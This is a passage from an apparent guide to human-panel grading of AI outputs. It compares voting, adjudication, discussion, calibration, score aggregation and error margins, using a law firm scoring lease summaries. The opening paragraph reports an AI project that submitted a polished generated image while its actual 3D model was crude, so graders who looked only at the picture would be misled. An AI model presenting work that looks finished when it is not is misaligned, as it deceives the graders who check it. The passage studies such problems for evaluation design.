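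A vote could also go wrong here, as one of GPT-5.5's projects shows. It submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A grader had to open the 3D model to find this out. If only one grader in three did so, the two who had looked only at the picture could outvote the one who had opened it.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard still lists 94.4% agreement alongside the 2026 scores. That figure comes from evaluations of the much weaker systems of 2025, and the original researchers expected agreement to fall as AI work became more complex.

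### Adjudication by a senior reviewer

If the firm sends split verdicts to a partner for adjudication, it has to decide what the partner sees. If the partner sees only that two solicitors said "not met" and one said "met", the easiest thing is to side with the two, which gives the same result as a majority vote but takes longer. If the partner also sees C's note, "renewal right, but see clause 31", they can settle the question in a few minutes. If the partner sees neither the verdicts nor the note, the new verdict is independent but requires another full reading, and the partner could miss the invented term as well.

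*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) used adjudication to set the correct answers for a test of an AI system. Two people answered questions about cancer patients' records. When their answers differed, or only one of them could answer, a senior haematologist (a specialist in blood diseases) decided, using the same records up to the same date. If the haematologist couldn't answer either, the researchers left the question out. They also recorded whether each disagreement would have affected the patient's treatment. A law firm could note which disagreements between reviewers would change its advice to a client.

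Some studies add a meeting as a further step. In the protocol for a trial of AI-assisted fracture detection, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis on the diagnostic accuracy*, two experienced radiologists read each X-ray separately and a third, more senior one settles their disagreements. All three meet members of the research team only if serious discrepancies remain.

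The result can depend on which senior person the firm asks. In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), a study of AI agents that turn engineering briefs into specifications, one of the two authors judged 41 contested records. The other later judged the same records without seeing the first author's verdicts. They agreed on 33, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.60. If two partners at the law firm differed as often, about one in five adjudicated verdicts would depend on which partner made the decision.

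In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) found a similar problem with medical experts who adjudicated possible errors in chatbots' answers to health questions. Two experts who judged the same passage agreed 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.05 because both nearly always found an error.

They also found that many errors go undiscovered when an adjudicator sees only the passages on which reviewers disagree. The first reviewers had disagreed about 402 passages. An AI model flagged another 389 that no first reviewer had marked as wrong, and adjudicators confirmed errors in most of the two groups combined. In 70.3% of comparisons between a first reviewer and a medical adjudicator on the same passage, only the adjudicator found an error. In 2.6%, only the first reviewer did. These figures exaggerate how often reviewers miss errors in general, because the researchers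 chose passages where a reviewer or the model had suggested an error, and the adjudicators read the comments describing it. But they show why the law firm should also send its partner a few summaries on which all three solicitors agreed.

### What a match with the adjudicated verdict means

In *MoveBench*, three experts independently scored an AI model's answers to 30 questions against 300 criteria. A senior expert then reviewed their disagreements to produce a reference score for each criterion. The three experts' original scores were within 0.2 of the reference 86.0%, 80.6% and 86.0% of the time.

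As *MoveBench* points out, these percentages do not show how often the experts agreed with one another, because the experts' own scores helped determine the reference. When all three gave the same score, that score became the reference, so each of them automatically matched it. When they disagreed, the senior's decision would usually match at least one of their scores.

A simplified calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the verdicts had been only "met" or "not met", and the senior had looked only at splits. The three experts' failures to match add up to 14.0 + 19.4 + 14.0 = 47.4 per 100 criteria. Each split produces one failure if the senior sides with the two experts who agree, and two failures if the senior sides with the one who doesn't:

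| Splits in which the senior sides with the majority | Criteria with a split | Average agreement between two experts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 47% | 68% |
| Three in four | 38% | 75% |
| None | 24% | 84% |

The same match rates could therefore come from experts who agreed on 68% of criteria or on 84%. Scores on a scale would give different figures, but the law firm's results would be just as ambiguous if it reported only how often its solicitors matched the partner. It should also publish the agreement between their original verdicts.

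The best AI grader in *MoveBench* matched the reference 76.3% of the time. The comparison favours the people who helped set the standard, as with the attorneys' majority vote in *Legal Research Bench*.

### Open discussion

In an open discussion, the three solicitors go through the lease together, and C points to clause 31. A and B can read it, see that they missed it and change their verdicts. Discussion can therefore let one person's evidence change the result, which no vote can do. It also reveals who is senior, who is confident and who speaks first, none of which is evidence about the lease.

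In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts about Switzerland, such as crime figures, five times each. Between attempts, some students saw other people's estimates but not the reasons for them. These students' estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's average did not become more accurate. Similarly, if A and B hear only that C disagrees with them, and C hears only that they disagree, all three may end up agreeing without anyone having opened the lease.

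Status affects whose correct answer a group accepts. In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Torrance gave problems to bomber crews made up of a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. Crews almost always adopted a correct answer if the pilot had it, but only about two-thirds of the time if the gunner, the lowest-ranking member, had it. If C is a trainee and A is a partner, the firm's panel may be less likely to accept a correct score from C than from A.

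Speaking order can matter even among equals. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), Anderson and Holt had people take turns guessing which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each person saw one privately drawn ball, which pointed to the right urn two-thirds of the time, and heard all the earlier guesses. If the first two guess the same urn, it makes sense for the third to agree, whatever the third ball shows. From then on the guesses add no new information, and two misleading draws can make the whole group wrong. Many participants did follow the earlier guesses. On C5, A and B could start such a chain by speaking first, which is one reason for the firm to collect written verdicts before anyone meets.

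Discussion helps most when a correct answer is easy to recognise once somebody explains it. In an experiment by Moshman and Geil (1998), students had to choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 9% of those working alone chose correctly, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. A vote could not have produced this result, because the wrong answers would have outnumbered the right ones. C5 also has an answer that reviewers can recognise, since A and B can check clause 31 for themselves. They can't check C4 (fit to send to a client unedited) in the same way, so discussing it may favour the most persuasive solicitor.

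Medical specialists also identify more cases after discussing them. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), three retina specialists graded photographs for eye damage from diabetes independently, then discussed their disagreements. The majority grade before discussion caught 88.1% of the cases they finally judged moderate or worse, and the other 11.9% were identified only through discussion. However, the researchers treated the discussed grade as correct, so they couldn't measure how often the specialists talked one another into a mistake.

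### Anonymous rounds and the Delphi method

The Delphi method is meant to let experts share their reasons without the pressure of a meeting. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation described it in *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963). Seven experts, who never met to discuss the question, estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to reduce American munitions production by a given amount. Over five rounds of questionnaires and interviews, the researchers asked each expert for estimates and reasons, and anonymously passed on information and considerations from the others. The estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs at the start and from 167 to 360 at the end.

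Nobody could check the final estimates, so the experiment shows that the experts converged but not that they became more accurate. The facilitator can also determine which way the group moves by deciding which comments are relevant. If the firm's facilitator summarised C's note as "one reviewer has concerns about renewal" and left out the clause number, A and B would have much less reason to look at the clause.

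The largest study of anonymous adjudication described here is *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019). The researchers recruited 36 sleep technologists, who classify recordings of brain activity, eye movements and muscle tone into stages of sleep. Before the main study, three technologists discussed their disagreements in person for 106 minutes. The researchers noticed jokes about people's grading styles and a bias towards the members who were most dominant or seemed most expert. Personal dynamics still affected a later video call, so the researchers switched to written comments under pseudonyms.

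In the main study, twelve panels of three classified 10,349 half-minute stretches of sleep. Panel members first worked alone, and they disagreed about 4,543 stretches (44%). Each member then took one turn reviewing the disagreements, with the others' classifications and reasons on screen. For every new verdict, members had to cite at least one rule from the official guidelines and state how far the recording met each condition of any rule they cited.

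After three rounds, 1,667 of the disputed stretches (37%) still had no unanimous verdict. Panels were more likely to remain split when their members had different amounts of experience, but the strongest predictors were disagreements about whether a feature, such as slow brain waves, was present in the recording. This is a good argument for asking reviewers to give their reasons criterion by criterion, so the firm can see exactly which fact or rule is in dispute.

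The reviews also changed results that doctors use. The share of sleep classified as REM (the stage with rapid eye movements) shifted by between -7.5 and +1.4 percentage points, and fell overall. The technologists said they trusted the final record more than their first one. But Schaekermann and colleagues had no independent correct answer to compare the scores with. They also had no comparison group that took a second look without seeing anyone's comments, so some of the improvement in agreement may have come from the second look itself, or from people giving in to others. One participant wrote, "Sometimes I still disagreed. Other times I changed my perspective."

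Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, compared several procedures on the same material. Two separate panels of three radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays, first alone and then in up to two rounds of anonymous online discussion, which resolved 88% of disagreements. The researchers measured how well the two panels agreed with each other under each procedure. These are the values of Krippendorff's alpha for three of the six conditions they studied:

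| Condition | One reader from each panel | Majority vote | Present if any reader saw it | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Radiologists disagreed about fractures because some had overlooked a subtle one, and they usually agreed it was there once another reader pointed it out. Accepting any reader's report of a fracture worked as well as discussion. Reviewers can likewise overlook an invented lease term and agree that it is there once someone points it out. With fluid in the lungs, readers saw the same marks but disagreed about whether they were serious enough to count. Discussion helped there, usually by settling on "absent", but accepting any reader's report did not. For nodules, which combined both difficulties, the majority vote did best.

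The law firm should therefore choose a procedure for each criterion. C5 needs a check whenever anyone reports an invented term, and C4 probably needs a discussion or a vote. Duggan and colleagues had no scan or other test to show who was right, which limits this evidence.

### Calibration meetings

A calibration meeting resembles an open discussion, but the solicitors use it to revise the rubric rather than the verdict. They each mark the same few summaries alone, then compare their verdicts and work out why they differ. They then reword the criterion or its instructions and mark some new summaries to see whether the change worked.

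On C5, the panel might learn at the meeting that A and B had checked the rent and dates against the lease but had assumed the rest of the summary was correct. The firm could add an instruction to check every statement and record its clause number. A and B would still have to recheck the first summary before settling its verdict, but the instruction should help with every later one. A vote or an adjudicator would have settled the first verdict without correcting how A and B check summaries.

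*Remote Labor Index* used a similar process. The researchers revised the instructions and checked the graders' work until agreement on a random subset of projects reached at least 85%, and the final version produced the 94.4%. Revising instructions to raise agreement is risky, however, because the solicitors could reach 100% on C5 by counting only invented rents, which are easy to spot. After each change, the firm should plant a few faults in new summaries and check whether the solicitors catch more of them.

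A record of past discussions can also train people who weren't there. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020), ten non-specialist eye-care professionals saw which difficult cases they had got wrong. Those who also read the specialists' discussions of the cases better understood the reasons for the correct diagnosis. C's note about clause 31 could help the next trainee in the same way.

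### Whether consensus can stand in for the correct answer

Customers often treat a panel's consensus as the correct answer, for instance when they use it to test an autograder. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Each output has one correct verdict on each criterion.
2. Competent reviewers recognise that verdict more often than not.
3. The panel's procedure removes more errors than it introduces.
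4. The customer has no better evidence of the correct verdict.

If all four premises hold, the consensus is the best available substitute for the correct answer, though it can still be wrong. On C5, the fourth premise fails because the firm has the lease, and even a unanimous panel would be weaker evidence than clause 31. The second premise fails for faults that most solicitors overlook, and the third fails if C defers to a partner.

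The main philosophical objection is to the first premise, that every item has a single true label. Aroyo and Welty reject it and trace disagreement to ambiguous material, incomplete guidelines and differences between people, as Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) summarise in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Barbara Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that much of this variation is information worth keeping, not noise. Basile and colleagues conclude that an evaluation should represent disagreement instead of forcing a consensus. Pandita and Homan (2026) make a similar case in *Thesis Proposal* and add that people sometimes disagree with themselves over time.

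The objection is convincing when the customer wants to know how people react. Suppose ten of the firm's clients read a summary and four misunderstand what they would have to pay for repairs. A majority vote gives the verdict "clear", but the firm would have a serious problem if four in ten clients signed a lease they misunderstood. Discussion among the clients would not help, because the next client will read the summary alone.

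The usual reply is that a customer's rubric sets a standard, so reviewers are not being asked for their own opinions. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger and colleagues (2022) call this *prescriptive* annotation, where everyone applies the one view set out in the guidelines. In *descriptive* annotation, the guidelines invite people to give their own views so that researchers can study the differences. The paper recommends that anyone collecting data explicitly choose one of these aims. If C3 requires plain words, the partner who accepted "full repairing obligations" misapplied the rubric, even if her reading would be reasonable elsewhere.

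The reply works only when the rubric covers the point in dispute. Suppose a summary mentions the unlimited repair costs only in a footnote, and the rubric doesn't cover footnotes. The solicitors should send the question back to whoever wrote C3, because if they settled it themselves, they would be making a rule that the firm should make.

Some evidence suggests that customers can reduce disagreement by giving reviewers better material. Borgohain and Mariathas studied doctors' verdicts on AI answers to medical questions. The odds of a split more than doubled when the question lacked context or had ambiguous wording, but were no higher than usual when medicine had no settled answer. This does not refute the objection, because missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. But it is a reason to check whether the solicitors had the whole lease, including any later amendments,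 before treating their disagreement as a legitimate difference of opinion.

If they did, and the rubric doesn't settle the point, "split" is a more accurate result than a verdict that one side accepted only to end the meeting. The firm can still count a split in the score by a rule it chose in advance. Whatever the result, the firm should keep the original verdicts with the consensus, because otherwise nobody could later discover that C had been right about clause 31.

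## Combining verdicts into one score

The fifteen verdicts on the lease summary give at least four different scores, depending on how the firm combines them:

| Rule | Working | Points out of 14 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the three totals | (11 + 12 + 2) / 3 | 8.33 | 0.60 |
| Median total | middle of 2, 11 and 12 | 11 | 0.79 |
| Majority on each criterion | 5 + 4 + 3 | 12 | 0.86 |
| Majority, but one report of an invented term is enough | 5 + 4 + 3 − 6 | 6 | 0.43 |

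If the pass mark is 10 points, the summary passes under the median and the majority and fails under the other two rules.

The *mean* gives every verdict some effect. One solicitor in three marked C5 (states a term that is not in the lease) as met, so the summary loses 2 of the 6 points. Averaging is reasonable for C4 (fit to send to a client unedited), where the solicitors may have different standards. It makes little sense for C5, because the summary either states such a term or doesn't, so the correct deduction is either 0 or 6.

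The *median* ignores how extreme the highest and lowest totals are. Reviewer C could have given 10 points or −6, and the median would still be 11. This protects the firm against a careless reviewer, but here it discards the total of the only solicitor who noticed clause 31. The median is also Reviewer A's total, so it reflects A's verdicts on C3 and C4, where the other two reviewers outvoted A.

Taking the *majority* on each criterion assumes that most of the panel is right, which was not so on C5.

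The *single-finding rule* suits faults that are easy to miss. Rao and Callison-Burch include it in their software as "any-vote", alongside majority, unanimous and weighted votes. The firm should use it only for criteria that describe faults, because on C1 it would award 5 points even if only one solicitor judged the criterion met.

### When one finding should outweigh two failures to find

Suppose, as before, that each solicitor independently catches 60% of invented terms and wrongly reports one in 5% of clean summaries. Suppose also that one summary in ten contains an invention. Exactly one of the three solicitors will report a term in 28.8% of the summaries with an invention (3 × 0.6 × 0.4²) and in 13.5% of the clean ones (3 × 0.05 × 0.95²). So

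chance that a lone report is right = (0.1 × 0.288) / (0.1 × 0.288 + 0.9 × 0.135) ≈ 19%

The two solicitors who found nothing are probably right. The firm would still do better to accept the third's report and reject the summary if sending a client an invented term does more than about four times as much harm as rejecting a sound summary.

The firm can also make lone reports more reliable by requiring solicitors to quote the suspect words and the clause that contradicts them. If that cut false reports from 5% to 1%, a lone report would be right 52% of the time. Once somebody has checked the clause, as with C's report on clause 31, the number of votes no longer matters, and the summary should lose all 6 points.

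### Votes on criteria and votes on the result

Suppose the firm passes a summary only if it meets C1, C2 and C3. It can take a vote on each criterion or a vote on whether the summary passes:

| | C1 | C2 | C3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | met | met | not met | fail |
| Reviewer B | met | met | met | pass |
| Reviewer C | met | not met | met | fail |
| **Majority** | **met** | **met** | **met** | **fail** |

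By majority vote, the solicitors find that the summary meets each of the three criteria but fails overall. Each solicitor's verdicts are consistent, but the majority verdicts conflict because one pair of solicitors supports C2 and a different pair supports C3, with only Reviewer B in both pairs.

Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. Kornhauser and Sager described it in courts in 1986, and the mathematician Poisson seems to have noticed a similar problem in 1837, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*. The conflict can be sharper than in the lease example. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Separate majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device would work and that the loss of pay is bearable, yet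 all three vote against buying it. Likewise, if each solicitor failed the summary on a different criterion, they would all reject it, but it would pass a majority vote on every criterion.

List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. They considered any procedure that turns individual verdicts into group verdicts and meets three conditions:

- It accepts every combination of verdicts, as long as each person's own verdicts are consistent (*universal domain*).
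- It gives the same result if two people swap their verdicts (*anonymity*).
- It settles each question only from the votes on that question, and by the same rule for every question (*systematicity*).

They proved that no such procedure can guarantee group verdicts that answer every question, never contradict one another and include everything that follows logically from them. The theorem applies when at least two people judge at least two separate questions and also judge whether the answer to both is yes.

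The lease table is enough to prove this for a panel of three. C1 can be left out because nobody disputes it. Two solicitors say the summary meets C2, two say it meets C3, and two say it fails. Under anonymity and systematicity, the panel must treat these three statements alike, so it contradicts itself whether or not two votes are enough to accept a statement. If two votes are enough, the panel holds that the summary meets both criteria but fails. If they aren't, the panel must accept the opposite of all three statements, so the summary meets neither criterion but passes.

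Giving each question its own voting rule doesn't help much. Dietrich and List later required only that votes on one question not affect the verdict on another, and that the panel's verdict match its members' when they all agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the only procedures that meet both requirements and always work for questions connected like these are dictatorships, which copy the same person's verdicts every time.

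The firm therefore has to give something up:

| Procedure | What the firm gives up | Result for this summary |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the criteria and derive the result | The same rule for every question | Pass |
| Vote only on the result | Group verdicts on the criteria | Fail, without an agreed reason |
| Let a partner decide, always or only when votes conflict | An equal say for everyone | Up to the partner |
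| Discuss until the verdicts fit together | A procedure that works for any set of verdicts | Depends on the discussion |
| Require a very large majority | An answer to every question | Unresolved |

Discussion doesn't have to produce complete agreement. List showed that majority voting stays consistent if an odd number of people can stand in a line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. Solicitors who differ only in severity fit this pattern, because the lenient ones accept everything the strict ones do. A and C don't fit it, because each failed a criterion that the other passed.

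List and Pettit define a large enough majority as more than (k − 1)/k of the votes on k questions. Three criteria and a result make four questions, so more than three quarters of the panel must agree. On a panel of three solicitors, all three must agree, so the firm would have to send C2, C3 and the result to adjudication.

In practice the main choice is between voting on the criteria and voting on the result. Suppose each solicitor is right on each criterion 80% of the time, independently. A summary that meets all three criteria then passes 72% of the time if the panel votes on criteria, but only 52% of the time if it votes on the result, because a single mistake makes a solicitor reject the whole summary. A summary that fails one criterion wrongly passes 8% of the time if the panel votes on criteria and 4% if it votes on the result. Voting on criteria is usually better, and it lets the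 firm explain its decision. A firm might prefer to vote on the result if passing a bad summary would be much worse than rejecting a good one.

### Weights and penalties

Once the panel has a verdict on each criterion, the firm usually divides the points earned by the maximum, as *MKA* does. The weights can then decide which of two assistants wins. Suppose that on one lease, Assistant X meets C1 to C4 but invents a term, while Assistant Y meets only C1 and C2 and invents nothing:

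| Scoring rule | Assistant X | Assistant Y | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 | Y |
| Penalty for C5 cut from 6 to 4 | 10 of 14 | 9 of 14 | X |
| C3 raised from 3 to 5 | 10 of 16 | 9 of 16 | X |
| C5 as a gate | fail | 9 of 14 | Y |
| Pass only with a perfect score | fail | fail | neither |

Such reversals happen only when two assistants have close scores and different faults. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) held the criteria and verdicts fixed, varied the weights and the grouping of criteria, and found no consistent improvement in the quality of the scores. Weights also matter less when scores on the criteria rise and fall together. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), even the two least related of the five criteria had a correlation of 0.45, and the rubric probably measured only two or three separate qualities.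 But each criterion still affected which outputs were acceptable, three of them mainly by blocking outputs close to the pass mark. The firm should probably spend more time on its criteria and gates than on whether C1 deserves 4 points or 5.

The firm can at least check that the weights match what its solicitors believe. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) treats weights as claims about importance that a panel can test. It proposes a measure called *failure score retention*, the highest score an output can get if it fails one core criterion. A lease summary that fails only C3 (uncapped repair liability flagged) keeps 11 of 14 points, or 79%. If the solicitors would never accept such a summary, a pass mark of 75% is too low, and the firm should raise it or make C3 a gate.

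Some criteria don't apply to every output. If a lease has no break clause, marking C2 "not met" unfairly denies the assistant 4 points, and marking it "met" awards 4 unearned points. Dropping C2 reduces the maximum to 10, which makes rent and layout count for more. *MBABench-2.0* prevents this by giving each category of criteria a fixed share of the score and redistributing points only within the category. The firm could put C2 and C3 in a legal risks category worth 7 points, and C3 would be worth all 7 when there is no break clause. *MBABench-2.0*'s finance experts also used very unequal weights. When all 129 criteria apply, the accuracy of the final calculation is worth 10.36% of the score and the correct file extension is worth 0.08%.

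### Scores below zero and perfect scores

An output can lose more points than it earns, which makes its score negative. Rao and Callison-Burch raise negative scores to 0, while *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) keeps them. Suppose Assistant X gets 10 points on one lease and −6 on another, and Assistant Y gets 4 on both. X averages 2 points if the firm keeps the negative score and 5 if it raises that score to 0, which puts X ahead of Y. Raising negative scores to 0 makes scores easier to read, but an assistant that has already lost all its points can then invent more lease terms without lowering its score.

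A gate can create a similar problem if the firm records each failure as a zero, as Li and colleagues do for dangerous fitness advice, and averages the zeros with the other scores. An average of 0.60 could then come from ten mediocre answers or from six perfect answers and four dangerous ones. Counting gate failures separately is safer.

If the firm requires a perfect score, the result depends heavily on the rubric's length. Suppose an output is flawless and the panel gets each verdict right 98% of the time, independently. The output passes a ten-criterion rubric 82% of the time and a thirty-criterion rubric only 55% of the time. A customer therefore can't compare perfect-score rates across rubrics of different lengths.

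### Thresholds

A less drastic option is to give no credit below a minimum and partial credit above it. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, do this for 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 equally weighted criteria. An answer that meets s of the criteria gets

score = max(0, s − 9) / 21

An answer that meets 9 of the 30 criteria scores 0, one that meets 10 scores 4.8%, and one that meets 15 scores 28.6%. Only an answer that meets all 30 scores 100%. The aim is to stop an AI system from earning a respectable average with answers that each cover too little to be useful.

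To set the threshold, the researchers asked doctors to answer 285 of the cases and had other doctors score the answers, which met an average of 10.19 criteria. This method is better than choosing a round number, but the median was 9, so at least half of the doctors' answers would have scored zero. Zheng and colleagues accordingly say that the threshold is not a universal standard of clinical safety. Since all criteria count equally, an answer could also reach the threshold while leaving out an urgent warning.

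Eleven AI models met 39.6% to 52.1% of the criteria but got threshold scores of 17.8% to 32.9%. The researchers attribute the gap to answers that meet a few scattered criteria without reaching the threshold. However, the formula would produce a gap of this size even if every answer reached the threshold. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 met 15.6 criteria per case on average. If it had met that many in every case, its score would have been about 32%, slightly lower than its actual 32.9%.

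Other figures are better evidence that some answers covered too little. In 2,608 of 27,500 answers, the model met eight or nine criteria, just missing the threshold, and on 160 cases no model reached it. The threshold didn't change the ranking of the eleven models, so it would not have helped a customer choose between them. It is more useful for deciding whether a particular answer covers enough. The law firm could set its own minimum by having solicitors summarise some of the leases under normal working conditions and mixing their summaries with the assistant's before the panel scores them.

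### Averaging over many outputs

When outputs have different rubrics, the firm can average the percentage scores or pool all the points. Suppose a short lease has a rubric worth 10 points and a long one has a rubric worth 40:

| | Short lease | Long lease | Average of percentages | Pooled points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant X | 9 of 10 | 20 of 40 | 70% | 29 of 50 (58%) |
| Assistant Y | 5 of 10 | 28 of 40 | 60% | 33 of 50 (66%) |

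X is better if each lease counts equally, and Y is better if each point does. *An Inspectable LLM Council* has between 16 and 77 criteria per task and gives every task equal weight. Otherwise, some tasks would count several times as much as others just because their lists of criteria were longer. Equal weight suits a firm whose clients each care about their own lease. If 90% of those leases are short, the firm should also give short leases 90% of the weight.

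### Error margins

Thirty summaries with five criteria and three solicitors produce 450 verdicts, but these tell the firm much less than 450 independent verdicts would. If a summary garbles the break clause, all three solicitors are likely to mark it down, and if the lease itself is badly drafted, the summary may fail several criteria at once. Statisticians call such groups of related data *clusters*. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in AI models, gives the survey statistician Leslie Kish's formula for the effect:

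design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of verdicts per output and ρ (rho) is the correlation between verdicts on the same output. Dividing the total number of verdicts by the design effect gives the number of independent verdicts that would be equally informative. If 80% of the firm's 450 verdicts favour the assistant, the 95% error margin depends on ρ as follows:

| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent verdicts | Margin in percentage points |
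|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 450 | ±3.7 |
| 0.3 | 5.2 | 87 | ±8.4 |
| 1 | 15 | 30 | ±14.3 |

The firm doesn't need to estimate ρ. It can give each summary one score and calculate the margin from the thirty scores:

margin = 1.96 × (standard deviation of the scores) / √30

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this approach when each question has several answers, and gives a more general formula for questions that come in groups. On one reading test, where many questions share a passage, the correct margin of error was about three times as large as the one calculated by treating every question as independent.

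The formula for the mean doesn't apply to a median or a score with a gate. For these, the firm can use the bootstrap, drawing thirty summaries at random from its thirty, with repeats allowed, then recalculating the score, and repeating both steps thousands of times. *evalci* (2026) explains that each draw must take a whole cluster, here a summary with all its verdicts.

The summaries may form clusters too, for instance if ten of the leases use the same landlord's template. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of AI graders, took its 250 test items on relevance from only 50 topics. Recalculating the margins by topic or source document didn't change its conclusions, but an earlier version of the analysis had missed some of the grouping because it relied on the items' names. The firm should record in advance which template each lease uses.

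Thirty outputs is also a small sample for these methods. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests and found that the usual 95% margins contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. With few questions, even margins adjusted for clusters were too narrow. When every output passes, the usual method wrongly gives a margin of zero. For pass rates, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that works better for small samples. If none of the thirty summaries contains an invented term, the Wilson interval for the rate of inventions runs from 0% to about 11%, so a partner who hears this result should know that a rate of one in ten is still possible.

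If two assistants summarise the same leases, the firm should subtract one score from the other for each lease and calculate the margin from the differences. Miller recommends this paired method wherever possible. Suppose each assistant's average has a margin of ±8.4 points and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, because both tend to score low on the same leases. The margin for the difference is ±11.9 points if the two sets of scores are treated as unrelated, but ±8.4 with the paired method. A lead of 10 points would therefore be statistically significant only by the paired method.

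All these margins of error account only for which leases were chosen. If the same three solicitors judge every summary and all of them are lenient, every score will be too high, and scoring more summaries will not reveal the leniency.

### What to publish with the total

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) show that a total score can hide important errors. They collected Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that appear above search results, for more than 3,400 health questions. An autograder scored them against rubrics written by doctors, which deduct points for faults such as telling a patient to double a dose of the blood thinner warfarin after missing one. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. They did much better on accuracy (54.2%) than on completeness (21.6%), so much of the loss came from omissions. But when a rubric named a specific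 false or potentially harmful claim, 22.2% of the overviews made it. Readers couldn't work out that rate from the total, though it is probably the figure a patient most needs.

The law firm should therefore publish how often summaries contain invented terms, along with the share that meets each criterion, the number of leases and the error margin. It should also state the rubric's version number, the rule for split verdicts and whether it cut scores off at zero. For the summary in the example, a useful record would look like this:

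| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Score by majority on each criterion | 12 of 14 |
| Reviewers' totals | 11, 12 and 2 |
| Criteria with split verdicts | C2, C3, C4 and C5 |
| Invented terms | One report, confirmed against clause 31 |
| Score after the check | 6 of 14 |

If the firm also publishes the fifteen verdicts, a client who disagrees with its weights or its voting rule can recalculate the score.

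## Estimating each reviewer's error with a statistical model

A majority vote counts every solicitor's verdict equally on every criterion. If Reviewer C is much better than the others at spotting invented lease terms, that reviewer's verdict on criterion C5 should count for more. But the firm would have to measure how good Reviewer C is without knowing which summaries contain invented terms. Statistical models can estimate both together from the pattern of verdicts across many summaries.

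### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the classic argument for majority voting in 1785. Suppose three solicitors are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently. All three are right 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. As the panel grows, the majority's accuracy keeps rising towards 100%.

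The theorem applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. It also assumes that all reviewers are equally accurate, that each is right more than half the time, and that their errors are independent.

A reviewer can be right more than half the time overall and still be wrong on most of the cases that matter. Suppose Reviewers A and B each catch only 40% of invented terms and wrongly flag 2% of clean summaries. If one summary in five contains an invented term, each reviewer is right 86% of the time. But a majority vote of three such reviewers would catch only 35% of the invented terms, and a majority vote of nine would catch 27%.

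Independence is also harder to achieve than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that people who never speak to each other can still make the same errors, because they share evidence, concepts and methods. Suppose solicitors judge 80% of summaries correctly 95% of the time, but the other 20% are so fluent and misleading that each solicitor is right about them only 20% of the time. Each solicitor's overall accuracy is still 80%, but the majority gains very little:

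| Solicitors on the panel | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, one summary in five misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 81.5% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 81.1% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 80.4% |

Adding solicitors beyond the third makes the majority slightly less accurate, because a larger panel is more likely to get the misleading summaries wrong. *Jury Theorems* describes the underlying problem as a tension between the theorem's assumptions. The solicitors' errors may well be independent among the misleading summaries alone, where they are usually wrong, but not across all summaries, where they are usually right.

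*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated errors affect a panel of nine AI models. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the one most often given by 100 people. Dividing the number of models by Kish's design effect, calculated here from the average correlation between their errors, gives the number of independent votes the panel is equivalent to. The average correlation was 0.391, so the design effect was 1 + 0.391 × 8 = 4.1, and the panel was equivalent to 9 / 4.1 = 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and the roughly 94% that Kohli calculated for independent errors. Even when all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

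In this and two similar tests, Kohli estimated that ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. People's errors therefore seem less alike than those of AI models, but the method is biased in people's favour. It drew ten answers at random from the 100 for each item, which hides any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes, and it treated the people's own majority answer as correct.

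### The Dawid–Skene model

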